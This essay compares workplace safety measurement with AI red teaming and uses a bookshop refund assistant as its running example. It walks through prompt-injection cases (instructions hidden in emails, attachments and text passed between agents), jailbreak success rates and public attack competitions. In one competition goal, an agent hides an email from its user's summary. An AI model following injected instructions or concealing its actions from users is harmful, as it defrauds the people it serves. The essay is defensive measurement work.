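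Google DeepMind uses a similar two-stage design against cyberattacks, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*. Known jailbreaks still worked more than 1% of the time with every method the company tried.

Classifiers also block legitimate work. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut Claude Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms. Anthropic continued to block riskier work such as virology and toxicology.

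### Corrective action

An organization chooses controls for hazards it knows about and takes corrective action after something has gone wrong. The steps the workshop followed after the torn sleeve also work for an AI system.

Suppose a red teamer gets the shop's assistant to refund a pair of boots that nobody returned. The immediate response is to reverse the refund and block that email. The underlying cause is that the assistant treats customers' text as instructions and can issue refunds without a check of the warehouse records. The chatbot that issues vouchers and the tool that reads suppliers' invoices may have the same weaknesses. Verifying the fix means attacking all three systems again and checking that customers who did return their boots still get their money.

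Investigators can easily settle for a control low in the hierarchy. Safety+Health, a trade magazine, describes an accident at a sampling station, after which the investigation focused on training, protective equipment and the station itself. The magazine asks whether the worker had needed to take the sample at all. The shop could similarly spend months teaching the assistant to distrust customers' stories when a simple lookup in the returns database would show whether they were true.

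The redesign by Cunningham and colleagues is a good example of fixing a cause. Instead of training the old classifiers on each successful attack, they changed what information the classifier received. Teams often fix one problem at a time instead. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) follows a guardrail that the security company Sangfor deployed on 30 March 2026. Between April and June, monitoring flagged threats that the guardrail had missed, and the researchers used six of them to train six successive versions. Three involved new jailbreak techniques, and three involved harmful topics that the guardrail had never covered. A team working this way should also test each new version on the earlier threats, since retraining can weaken existing protections.

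Looking for the same cause elsewhere includes checking real conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude briefly assesses each conversation for possible harm after it responds. On Claude Fable 5, this catches 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. That rate is 20 times the share of traffic that Anthropic's new classifiers flagged and would be too high for automatic blocking, but the method can help people decide what to review. Since June 2026, it has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

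### When a fix only looks complete

Suppose the shop has 120 recorded emails that once tricked the assistant, all with their instructions in the body of the message. Its team trains a filter on 100 of them, chosen at random, and tests it on the other 20. The filter blocks all 20, and the team reports an attack success rate of zero. But the filter doesn't read attachments, and when a tester puts the same instructions in an attached returns form, 15 of 20 attempts succeed. The filter didn't remove the underlying cause, and the test emails covered only one way to exploit it.

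*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) makes a related criticism of prompt injection classifiers with reported false-positive rates below 1% on their own test data. The rates are this low because the training and test examples come from the same distribution.

Published figures for a fix can be similarly narrow. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Anthropic's new classifier for Claude Fable 5 blocked one reported jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. This is good evidence about that technique, but it doesn't show how well the classifier would block a different technique with the same cause. GPT-5.5 got a perfect score in the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues with no added defense, but they warn against reading this as general robustness because the benchmark may lack strong enough attacks.

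A better retest includes the recorded attacks, new attacks on the same cause, and ordinary requests. Somebody who didn't build the fix should write the new attacks. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probes only on conversations from red teamers whose work was not in the training data. This is stricter than splitting prompts at random, because one person's attacks tend to resemble each other.

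Skilled people can miss a variant even when they try new attacks. Participants in a bounty program found no jailbreak that worked on all the target questions for an intermediate version of Anthropic's system. Expert red teamers outside the program then found some, using automated tools and substantial effort. Attackers who study a particular defense are an even harder test.

Automation may make thorough retests more practical. In October 2026 Anthropic reported comparing an automated red teaming system with human bounty hunters on eight questions and three generations of classifiers. The system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 combinations. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties ran for weeks or months.

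### Changes that call for a retest

A fix that passes every test can stop working when something else changes. Suppose the workshop fits the press with a heavier flywheel. The guard's switch still cuts the power when the guard opens, but the belt now keeps moving for several seconds. Under management of change, the workshop would catch this before fitting the flywheel. For an AI system, the equivalent is a list of changes that trigger a retest before release. The list below is an inference from the workplace rule, with evidence where researchers have tested a similar change.

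| Change | Why an earlier pass may no longer count | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| New or retrained model | The same attacks succeeded between 0% and 36% of the time across five models. Ordinary further training undid circuit breaking. | All recorded attacks, plus new ones |
| New tool | A search tool can supply knowledge that filtering kept out. | What the system can now find, change or send |
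| New system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | The new text may drop or contradict an instruction that a safeguard relied on. | Attacks that the old instructions helped to stop |
| New data source | More outsiders can put text in front of the model. | Prompt injection through that source |
| New or adjusted safeguard | A looser one may let attacks through, and a stricter one may block ordinary work. | Attacks and ordinary requests |
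| Connection to another AI agent | Untrusted data from one agent may reach the next as an instruction. | The whole chain of agents |

The table's last row comes from the main experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues. They connected several agents, each with its own CaMeL protection, and found that the protection didn't carry over to the group. One agent correctly treated a piece of text as untrusted, then included it in a request to a second agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. Average attack success fell from 12.9% without CaMeL to 0.2% with it, and every remaining success crossed a boundary between agents in this way. When the researchers passed instructions and data between agents through separate channels, no attack succeeded. A company that tested each agent alone would not have found the problem.

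A safeguard change such as Anthropic's loosening of the biology blocks calls for a retest. The change was meant to block fewer harmless questions, and a count of blocked questions would show whether it did. Only new attacks would show whether the looser classifier also blocks fewer dangerous requests.

A shop that rents its model from a supplier may get an updated version without choosing to. ISO 45001 requires employers to review the consequences of unintended changes as well as planned ones, so the shop should record which version it tested and check regularly that it is still running that version. The standard also treats new knowledge about hazards as a change. For a red team, this would include a newly published attack technique, even if the product is the same. Entry EA-014 should therefore list new attack techniques among the changes that bring its next review forward.

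## Injury rates and attack success rates

Register entry EA-014 records that a hidden instruction worked in 84 of 600 attempts, an attack success rate of 14%. The injury rate, which divides injuries by hours worked, is a similar measure for workplaces. Managers use both rates to track improvement, but both are less informative than they look. The problems are easier to see in injury rates, which employers have relied on for about 50 years.

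### The recordable injury rate

The usual measure of workplace injuries in the United States is the total recordable incident rate (TRIR). It equals the number of recordable injuries and illnesses, multiplied by 200,000 and divided by the hours worked. An injury or illness is recordable if it is work-related and leads to loss of consciousness, medical treatment beyond first aid, days away from work, restricted work or a transfer to another job. A hundred full-time employees work about 200,000 hours a year, so a TRIR of 3 means roughly three recordable cases a year per 100 full-time employees.

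Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020) report in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* that companies use TRIR to compare themselves with competitors, choose contractors and evaluate managers. They point out that TRIR gives a cut needing four stitches the same weight as a death. It also leaves out near misses, so the torn sleeve at the press would not affect the workshop's TRIR.

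Their main objection is that most companies have too few injuries for the rate to mean much. They treat each hour of work as a trial with the same tiny chance of injury, independent of every other hour. A company with one recordable injury in 200,000 hours has a TRIR of 1.0, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.18 to 5.66. The method used to calculate such an interval captures the true rate about 95% of the time. If the company has two injuries in the same number of hours the next year, its TRIR doubles and the interval becomes 0.55 to 7.29. The intervals overlap so much that the doubling is very weak evidence of a change.

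If the company's true rate stays at 1.0, it will have no injuries in 37% of years, one in 37%, and two or more in 26%. A manager with a bonus for injury-free years would collect it more than a third of the time without improving anything. Hallowell and colleagues mistakenly call a TRIR below 0.18 unusually low for this company. A year without injuries has a TRIR of zero, and their own chart shows a 37% chance of that. The interval shows which underlying rates are plausible and doesn't predict next year's count.

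More data narrows the interval slowly. Five injuries in a million hours also give a TRIR of 1.0, with an interval of 0.43 to 2.34. A company would need about 300 million hours, or a year's work by 150,000 people, to narrow the interval to between 0.95 and 1.05. Each further decimal place of precision takes about 100 times as many hours.

### Evidence from ten construction companies

Hallowell and colleagues also fitted statistical models to the past injury rates of each of ten construction companies and tested how well the models predicted later rates. They concluded that TRIR is 96% to 98% random, meaning that the best model predicted the observed rate in only 2% to 4% of trials. This figure measures how poorly the models forecast injury rates, not how many injuries are due to bad luck or how much safety measures matter. Reasonable predictions needed at least 100 months of data, far more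 than a client usually considers when choosing a contractor.

The study found no association between total recordable incident rate (TRIR) and deaths either, so a company with a falling TRIR could not assume that its workers were less likely to be killed.

The stated size of the paper's data set, 3.26 trillion hours over 15 years, can't be right. At 2,000 hours per worker per year, it would require about 109 million full-time workers, or nearly 11 million at each company. The paper's summary page gives the period as 17 years, which would still require 96 million workers. The peer-reviewed version that Hallowell and colleagues published in 2021 repeats the total. A total of 3.26 billion hours would imply a more believable 11,000 workers per company, but neither version gives that figure.

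The finding about deaths depends on these records, but the interval calculations don't and can be checked with a calculator. Suppose the true total was 3.26 billion hours and one worker in 10,000 died each year. The records would then contain about 160 deaths, or roughly one per company per year. With so few deaths, a modest link to TRIR would be hard to detect. The study gives employers good reason not to use TRIR as a substitute for measuring fatal risk, but it doesn't prove that the two are unrelated.

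### Heinrich's triangle

Deaths are too rare for most companies to measure the risk directly, so employers had reason to hope that minor injuries would predict it. Heinrich's triangle, also called the safety pyramid, holds that minor and severe accidents occur in fixed ratios and have the same underlying causes. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed it in 1931 with a ratio of one major injury to 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. If he was right, a company could estimate its risk of a severe accident by counting its small ones, and reduce that risk by preventing them.

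Suppose workers at a factory cut their fingers 40 times a year, and there is a small chance of somebody falling through its fragile roof. The factory buys better gloves and the cuts fall to 20, which roughly halves the injury rate but leaves the roof as dangerous as before. The ratio of minor to fatal injuries has changed because the cuts and the potential fall have different causes.

The triangle is more plausible for a single hazard. A drive belt that tears a sleeve could also take off an arm, and the same guard would prevent both. But it is a mistake to add up accidents from unrelated hazards and expect the total to track the worst accidents. The results from Hallowell and colleagues fit this explanation but include too few deaths to confirm it or rule it out.

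An overall attack success rate can mislead in the same way. Suppose a red team makes 900 attempts to get the ending of a novel from the bookshop's assistant and 100 attempts to get another customer's address. It succeeds 180 times with the ending and twice with the address, for an overall rate of 18.2%. The shop then improves its protection of endings, and only 45 of those attempts succeed. The overall rate falls to 4.7%, but attempts to get an address still succeed 2% of the time. Separate rates for each kind of harm would have shown that only the protection of endings had improved.

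### Confidence intervals for attack success rates

A red team can get more data than a safety manager can. It can make a thousand attempts in an afternoon, while a company can't reasonably work another 300 million hours to improve its statistics. The interval that Hallowell and colleagues use, called the Wilson interval, works for both:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

In the Wilson formula, p is the observed success rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. A simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1−p)/n), wrongly gives an interval from zero to zero when no attack succeeds. The additional terms in the Wilson formula prevent this.

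| Successes | Attempts | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 5% | 2.2% to 11.2% |
| 10 | 100 | 10% | 5.5% to 17.4% |
| 50 | 1,000 | 5% | 3.8% to 6.5% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10% | 8.3% to 12.0% |
| 0 | 1,000 | 0% | 0% to 0.38% |

Suppose ten of 100 attacks succeed before a fix and five of 100 succeed afterward. Even if the fix did nothing, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five, so these results are weak evidence that the fix halved the attack success rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 10% to 5%, a red team would need about 430 attempts before the fix and another 430 after it.

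The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent, but repeated attempts with one prompt are not independent evidence about other prompts. Entry EA-014 has 12 test emails with 50 attempts each. If all 600 attempts are treated as independent, the 84 successes give an interval of 11.5% to 17.0%. Suppose, however, that two of the emails worked 42 times each and the other ten never worked. The company would then know a lot about those two emails but much less about how often a new email would work. Two successful emails out of 12 give an interval of 4.7% to 44.8%. More attempts with the same emails would not narrow this interval, so the team should write more emails.

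### Zero successes and repeated attempts

A red team that tries 1,000 attacks without success can rule out success rates above about 0.3% at 95% confidence, but it can't conclude that the rate is zero. If the true rate were 0.3%, the chance of 1,000 failures in a row would be 0.997^1000, or about 5%. (The table gives 0.38% because the Wilson interval leaves 2.5% on each side instead of 5% on one.) Dividing three by the number of attempts approximates this limit, and gives 0.5% for the 600 replays in EA-014.

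Even a rate below this limit can be dangerous if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. At 0.3% per attempt, it is about 95%. A system could therefore pass a 1,000-attempt test and still be very likely to fail against the next person who tries 1,000 times.

Willison (2026) discusses an assistant that withstood 6,000 prompt injection attempts. Dividing three by 6,000 gives an upper limit of 0.05% on the success rate, but only for attempts like those. Willison warns that a more sophisticated attack might succeed, and advises against deploying systems in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

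Published attack success rates usually rise more slowly over repeated attempts than the independence formula predicts. In the table below, the figures for the first model come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for the other two come from Schneier (2026), *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. The first row may come from a different set of attacks, so comparing columns within a row is safer than comparing the first model with the others.

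| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | about 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |

The likely reason is that some targets are much easier than others. Suppose an attack has a 47% chance of working in each of ten scenarios and no chance in 90 others. The average success rate for one attempt is 4.7%, but repeating the attack can't make it work in more than 10% of the scenarios. Readers can't tell from the one-attempt rate whether a system is slightly vulnerable everywhere or very vulnerable in a few places. A report should therefore give the rate after one attempt and after many, preferably for each scenario.

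Attack success rates also depend on the setting. According to VentureBeat, prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without additional safeguards, they succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Safeguards reduced the second figure to 57.1%. A company that quoted only the coding result would be accurate, but that result might not apply to the way its customers use the model.

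### When two rates can be compared

The total recordable incident rate (TRIR) has an advantage over attack success rates because American employers all use the same definition of a recordable injury and the same unit of exposure. Each red team chooses its own attacks, definition of success and number of attempts per target.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this makes many published comparisons meaningless. They set two conditions for a sound comparison: the underlying quantities must be worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each rate must accurately measure its quantity (measurement validity). A medical study that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail the first condition, however many patients it had.

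A similar mismatch appears in a study of two jailbreaking methods on Meta's Llama 2. One method had an attack success rate of 89% and the other 31%, but the first had 392 attempts at each harmful request while the second had one. With 392 attempts, even a method that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested repetition alone. They sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to a small version of Llama 2, 50 times each, with no jailbreak and with a setting that makes responses more random. An automated judge counted at least one response as a success for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study that allowed about 50 attempts, the best of 17 jailbreaking methods had scored 88% on the same model, and most had scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the scores are not exactly comparable. But anyone who claims a new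 jailbreak is effective should first show that it beats asking the plain question many times.

The requests themselves can also be a problem, because a model that answers some of them would score badly without doing anything wrong. The 160 requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps, which no AI company's rules could reasonably be read to forbid. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities.

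Finally, somebody has to decide whether each attack succeeded. This is often another AI model, and it makes mistakes. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is:

(share of real successes that the judge catches) × α + (share of failures that it wrongly counts) × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that each have a true attack success rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. Their figures imply that on the first system, the judge catches 76% of real successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes, so the measured rate is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5, or 46%. On the second, it catches 90% and wrongly counts 30%, which gives 60%. The second system looks much less safe, although the two are equally safe. More attempts would make the measured rates more precise but would not correct the judge's errors. The remedy is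 for people to check a sample of the judge's decisions for each system separately.

Differences in how a test is run can also have large effects on scores. The AI company Reflection based one of its prompt injection tests on the AgentDojo benchmark but used different software to run the agents, so its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that its prompt injection scores are not directly comparable with public AgentDojo results. Reflection also measured how often 13 models went along with harmful requests while using tools. Eight of them, including Beam, scored 0.0% when the test placed each model at a fixed point in a prepared conversation, but between 4.4% and 37.0% when a simulated user pressed the request over as many as 15 turns. Beam scored 14.5% in the longer test. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the networking company Cisco, similarly found that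 adding conversations of several turns to single-prompt tests changed the ranking of models.

None of this applies to red teaming that only looks for examples. As Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge, one working attack proves a weakness exists, whatever the attack success rate. If the shop's assistant has refunded boots that were never returned, the shop doesn't need an interval to know it should fix the assistant.

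### Two public competitions

In March and April 2025, Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a public competition sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Participants attacked 22 models, which acted as agents in 44 simulated scenarios such as shopping for a user or handling medical records. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts by almost 2,000 people. More than 62,000 of the attempts succeeded, and participants elicited every type of behavior the organizers had asked for from every model.

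This result shows that none of the models was secure, but it can't be used to rank them, because with enough attempts all models fail, even fairly robust ones. Whether a large construction company has ever had an injury is a similarly poor measure of its safety. Attack success rates, which Gray Swan puts between 1.47% and 6.49%, distinguish the models better.

About 3.4% of all attempts succeeded, but the paper's breakdown by category averages 12.7%, probably because it uses a different denominator or weighting. In that breakdown, when participants attacked through the chat, they obtained confidential information 7.8% of the time and got the agent to take a forbidden action 4.2% of the time. When they hid instructions in material that the agent read, the figures were 29.8% and 36.8%, so forbidden actions became the more common failure. Because the pattern of failures changed with the method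 of attack, there is reason to doubt that AI failures occur in anything like Heinrich's fixed ratios.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor competition focused on hidden instructions, in which 464 participants attacked 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply gave the user no sign of it. For example, for one attack to count, the agent had to mark an email about an urgent deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

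Participants could try an attack and see the response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. They made 271,588 attempts and 67,634 submissions, and 8,648 attacks succeeded, which is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. A company that compared its rate per submission with someone else's rate per attempt would be off by a factor of four.

Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants found at least one working attack against Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted toward the results, but against Opus in only 13. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks.

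With this many attempts, the confidence intervals are very narrow. For agents that used tools, the rate was 4.82%, with an interval of 4.68% to 4.96%. These intervals understate the uncertainty because the attempts were not a random sample. Participants chose which models and scenarios to attack, a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence, and many reused attacks that had worked. In a sample of successful attacks that the researchers examined, 63 were near-copies of one template, all from the same person. Another competition with different people could easily produce a rate outside the interval.

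Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading the attack success rates as measures of security in real use. Participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for, whereas a real attacker would usually have to guess. But an agent may process thousands of emails or web pages a day, so even a low rate could lead to frequent failures if many of them contained attacks.

### Forecasting rare failures

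Dziemian and colleagues also reran successful attacks against the same models, and some failed the second time. Each prompt therefore has some probability of producing the unwanted behavior. An ordinary test records only whether the behavior occurred, so it can't distinguish a prompt that would work once in 100 attempts from one that would work once in a billion if both fail during the test.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these probabilities in a four-step method to predict failures too rare to appear in a small test.

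1. Collect a sample of perhaps 1,000 prompts and estimate each one's probability, p, of producing the behavior. This can mean sampling many responses or, more cheaply, calculating how likely the model is to write one specific harmful answer.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
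4. Extend the line to find the score that one prompt in 100,000 should reach, and convert it back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the upper tail approaches a form in which this relationship is linear.

As a simplified example with two points, suppose the top 1% of prompts have at least a 0.01% chance of working, and the top 0.1% have at least a 0.1% chance. The value of −log p (using natural logarithms) falls from 9.21 to 6.91, or 0.75 times its earlier value. If each further tenfold increase in prompts also multiplies it by 0.75, the best prompt in 10,000 would have about a 0.56% chance of working, and the best in 100,000 about a 2.1% chance. The developer could predict this even if every prompt in the original test had failed.

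Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 prompts for each. They made forecasts from small subsets of prompts and compared them with the best prompts in much larger subsets. When they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, including some that started from only 100 prompts, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off.

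Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they would make a developer too confident. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts instead of the ten riskiest. A factor of ten is still a wide margin for deciding whether to release a product. But a developer can at least use a forecast to tell a system that is close to failing from one that is not, while a count of zero successes would look the same for both.

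The researchers also estimated the chance of at least one harmful response when each prompt is tried once. This combined risk can be high even when no single prompt is likely to work, just as a 0.1% chance of success per attempt becomes a 63% chance of at least one success over 1,000 attempts. Their estimate lets each prompt have a different probability, so it avoids the assumption that made the simple formula overestimate the effect of repetition.

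The forecasts depend on several other assumptions. The test prompts must come from the same distribution as the prompts that the system will receive later, which is more realistic for ordinary users than for attackers who change their methods. The ten riskiest prompts must be typical of the tail, so an unlucky sample can distort the whole forecast. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000. They expect the method to work at larger scales, but going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million.

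## Leading indicators and tests of safeguards

A red team can forecast rare failures because it can attack a model thousands of times. Refinery managers can't rehearse an explosion, so they have to judge its risk from more frequent events, and managers at BP's Texas City refinery relied on the wrong ones.

### The Texas City explosion

On 23 March 2005, operators at the refinery restarted a unit after maintenance and pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for over three hours without letting any out. The CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, found that the tower's level indicator showed the liquid falling while it was rising, and that a separate alarm never went off. The liquid overflowed into a drum and shot out of its vent stack, which was open to the air. The vapor caught fire, most likely from an idling pickup truck. The explosion killed 15 contractors working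 in and around temporary trailers and injured 180 other people.

In July 2004, managers at BP's Texas City refinery reported a "best ever" recordable injury rate to the company's head of refining. When the refinery had its explosion in 2005, the contractors had just come back from a lunch celebrating their injury record, according to EHS Today's *CSB Critical Lessons from 2005 BP Texas City Refinery Explosion Ignored*.

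BP set up an outside review under former US secretary of state James Baker. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence of good process safety. Process safety means preventing leaks, fires and explosions, which can kill many people at once. Most recordable injuries come from personal safety hazards such as falls and vehicle accidents, so a refinery can prevent nearly all of those and still have a process safety failure such as an overfilled tower.

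BP had more relevant data. The CSB reports that leaks and other releases at the refinery rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. In over three-quarters of the tower's startups in the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the level indicator's range. Staff completed 95% of their agreed process safety tasks on time in 2002 but only 79% in 2004. The refinery's process safety manager said the rate had fallen since 2003, when it stopped counting toward bonuses.

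The Baker Panel partly blamed BP's reliance on lagging indicators, which measure harm or failure that has already happened. Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, disagrees, because a count of releases is also a lagging indicator and would have been a good one. He argues that the injury rate was a poor indicator because it measured a different kind of hazard.

Deaths at a single refinery are too rare for a meaningful rate, so Hopkins advises its managers to count something more frequent, such as leaks.

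### The four tiers of API RP 754

In 2007 the CSB asked the American Petroleum Institute (API) and the steelworkers' union to write a standard for measuring process safety. The standard, API RP 754, first appeared in 2010. Keim (2012), in *API Presentation to U.S. CSB Panel Discussion*, describes its four tiers, which run from the most lagging indicators to the most leading. Leading indicators measure preventive work or the state of controls before any harm occurs. The right-hand column below gives inferred equivalents for the shop's refund assistant.

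| Tier | What a refinery counts | Possible equivalent for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases of material with greater consequences | A thief uses the assistant to steal a large sum or many customers' data |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | The assistant pays a few false refunds |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems, such as operating outside safe limits | The assistant requests a false refund, and a software cap blocks it |
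| 4 | Daily discipline: overdue tasks, training, equipment checks and emergency drills | Overdue fixes and missed retests |

An overfilled tower would count in Tier 3 even if nothing leaked. The faulty level indicator should have appeared in Tier 4 as a failed check on safety-critical equipment.

Companies have to use indicators from all four tiers. The standard precisely defines Tier 1 and Tier 2 events so that companies can publish comparable rates, calculated as events per 200,000 hours worked. Tiers 3 and 4 are for internal use because each site has different equipment and safeguards. An AI company could similarly publish its incidents under a shared definition and keep most red team measurements internal, because those measurements depend heavily on the test used.

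Even the precise definitions need updating. The fourth edition, published in August 2026, adjusts for inflation the damage costs that place an event in Tier 1 or 2 (API, 2026). If the dollar thresholds stayed fixed, smaller and smaller fires would count as repair prices rose, and a refinery's record could get worse with no change in its safety.

The drafting committee was narrower than the CSB had wanted. The CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022) notes that the committee included no regulators, environmental groups or community leaders. The steelworkers' union took part in 10 of 11 meetings and calls in 2008 and 2009 but eventually withdrew, according to the CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2023).

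### High-energy control assessments

Under Tiers 3 and 4, companies choose their own indicators. *Measuring & Monitoring Safety Performance With High-Energy Control Assessments* (Oguz Erkal and Hallowell, 2023) proposes a single measure that any company could use. An observer visits a crew at work, lists the hazards with enough energy to kill, and checks whether each has a control that would prevent a serious injury even if somebody made a mistake.

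"High energy" means more than 1,500 joules, the level above which contact with a person is most likely to cause a serious injury or death. An 80-kilogram worker who falls two meters hits the ground with about 1,570 joules. Observers can often use a set of 13 icons instead of calculating the energy, because the icons cover about 85% of the high-energy hazards that cause serious injuries and deaths.

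A control counts as a direct control only if it meets three conditions:

1. It targets the particular hazard.
2. It removes the energy or reduces the exposure to below 1,500 joules when people install, verify and use it properly.
3. It still works if a worker makes an unintentional mistake during the job.

Training and warning signs fail the third condition. A machine guard can pass all three, but an observer who finds it lying on the floor has to record the control as absent. The score is:

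HECA = hazards with a direct control / all high-energy hazards observed

In Oguz Erkal and Hallowell's example, a crew uses a crane to lift a shelter over a pipe. The observer finds nine high-energy hazards. Five have direct controls; for example, the power line is switched off and the pipe rests on properly engineered supports. The other four (the suspended load, its swinging, a moving machine and passing traffic) do not, so the score is 5/9, or 56%. The observer thinks the only practical direct control for these four is a solid barricade, which the crew has not put up.

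The measure produces data quickly. A company that makes 100 safety observations a month could assess over 1,000 hazards a year, while it might have only one or two recordable injuries. But the score depends on what the observer notices. If the observer in the example had missed the traffic, the score would have risen to 5/8, or 63%.

### Evidence from companies

In 2023 Oguz Erkal and Hallowell acknowledged that nobody had tested whether the HECA score predicts future safety. The *CSRA Annual Safety in Practice Report* (Oguz Erkal, Bowley and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how companies use the score, from a survey of 72 members of the Construction Safety Research Alliance (CSRA). The alliance promotes research on these methods, so its members are probably keener on them than most companies.

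Nineteen of the companies (26%) carried out the assessments, but only 14 (19%) used the score as a performance metric. Several avoided doing so because they feared that a target would distort the data. Counts of preventive activities, such as inspections and training sessions, were the most common alternative to injury rates, and 47% of companies used them. Of the 24 companies that tied pay to safety, 21 still used the recordable injury rate (TRIR).

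The report also compares injury rates at companies that adopted two changes in practice with rates at companies that didn't. One change was using the Energy Wheel, a tool that helps workers spot hazards by type of energy. At the 14 of 27 companies that adopted it, TRIR then fell by an average of 0.43, or about 43%. The other was a decision to consider alternatives to TRIR. At the 13 of 29 companies that took this step, TRIR then rose by 0.35, or about 30%.

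Oguz Erkal and colleagues attribute the fall in the first group's injury rate to better hazard recognition and the rise in the second group's to more honest reporting. Both explanations are plausible, but the injury rate can't confirm either, because workers in the first group might have reported fewer of their injuries and those in the second might have been injured more often. The comparison also can't separate the effect of each change from the effects of other safety measures the companies introduced around the same time. Neither test measured serious injuries separately or examined HECA itself, so neither shows that a higher HECA score means fewer deaths.

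The case for API RP 754 has a similar gap. In 2012 Keim cited its rapid adoption, well-attended webinars and conference talks as signs of its usefulness, but these show interest in the standard, not that it reduced explosions. Companies can at least test their own indicators, and *Process Safety Metrics*, a workshop from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), teaches them to check each Tier 3 and Tier 4 indicator for its "leading value". One way is to see whether overdue inspections tend to rise before leaks do. If they never do, the company should probably track a different indicator.

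### Five proposed indicators for red teaming

The proposed indicators below adapt these workplace measures to AI red teaming. The predictions are hypotheses that a company would have to check against its own incidents.

| Proposed indicator | What to count | What it may predict | How people could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe-harm routes with a tested safeguard | Routes whose safeguard passed a recent test, divided by all known routes | Chance that an attack on a known route causes severe harm | Leave out difficult routes or split up safe ones |
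| Time from finding to verified fix | Days from recording a finding to a successful retest | How long attackers can use weaknesses the company knows about | Use an easy retest or record findings late |
| Recurrence of a vulnerability class | Share of fixed classes that a new attack exploits within a year | Whether future fixes will last | Call each recurrence a new class, or stop looking |
| Changes retested before release | Changes with a completed retest, divided by all changes that required one | Chance that an update brings an unnoticed weakness to users | Run a token test or label changes as minor |
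| Expert hours per new break | Total expert testing time, divided by new severe vulnerabilities found | Effort that a similarly skilled attacker would need | Hire weak testers or restrict their tools |

The first proposal is closest to HECA. A route is a way for an attacker to get from something they control, such as an email, to a severe harm. A safeguard should count only if it targets the route, has passed a recent test on the current version, and still works if the model does exactly what the attacker wants. This last condition replaces HECA's requirement that a control still work when a worker makes an unintentional mistake.

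Suppose the shop lists five routes. A software cap blocks large refunds, the payment system returns money only to the original card, and the assistant has no permission to delete orders. All three have passed recent tests. The only protection for customers' addresses is an instruction to the model, and nothing stops an attacker from collecting hundreds of refunds just below the cap, so the score is 3/5, or 60%.

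The shop could raise this score without improving anything by splitting the deletion route into orders, invoices and customer accounts, which would make it 5/7, or 71%. The score could also fall to 50% if the red team discovered a sixth route that is unprotected, even though the shop would then know more about its risks. Somebody outside the product team should keep the list, and managers should see the number of routes as well as the percentage.

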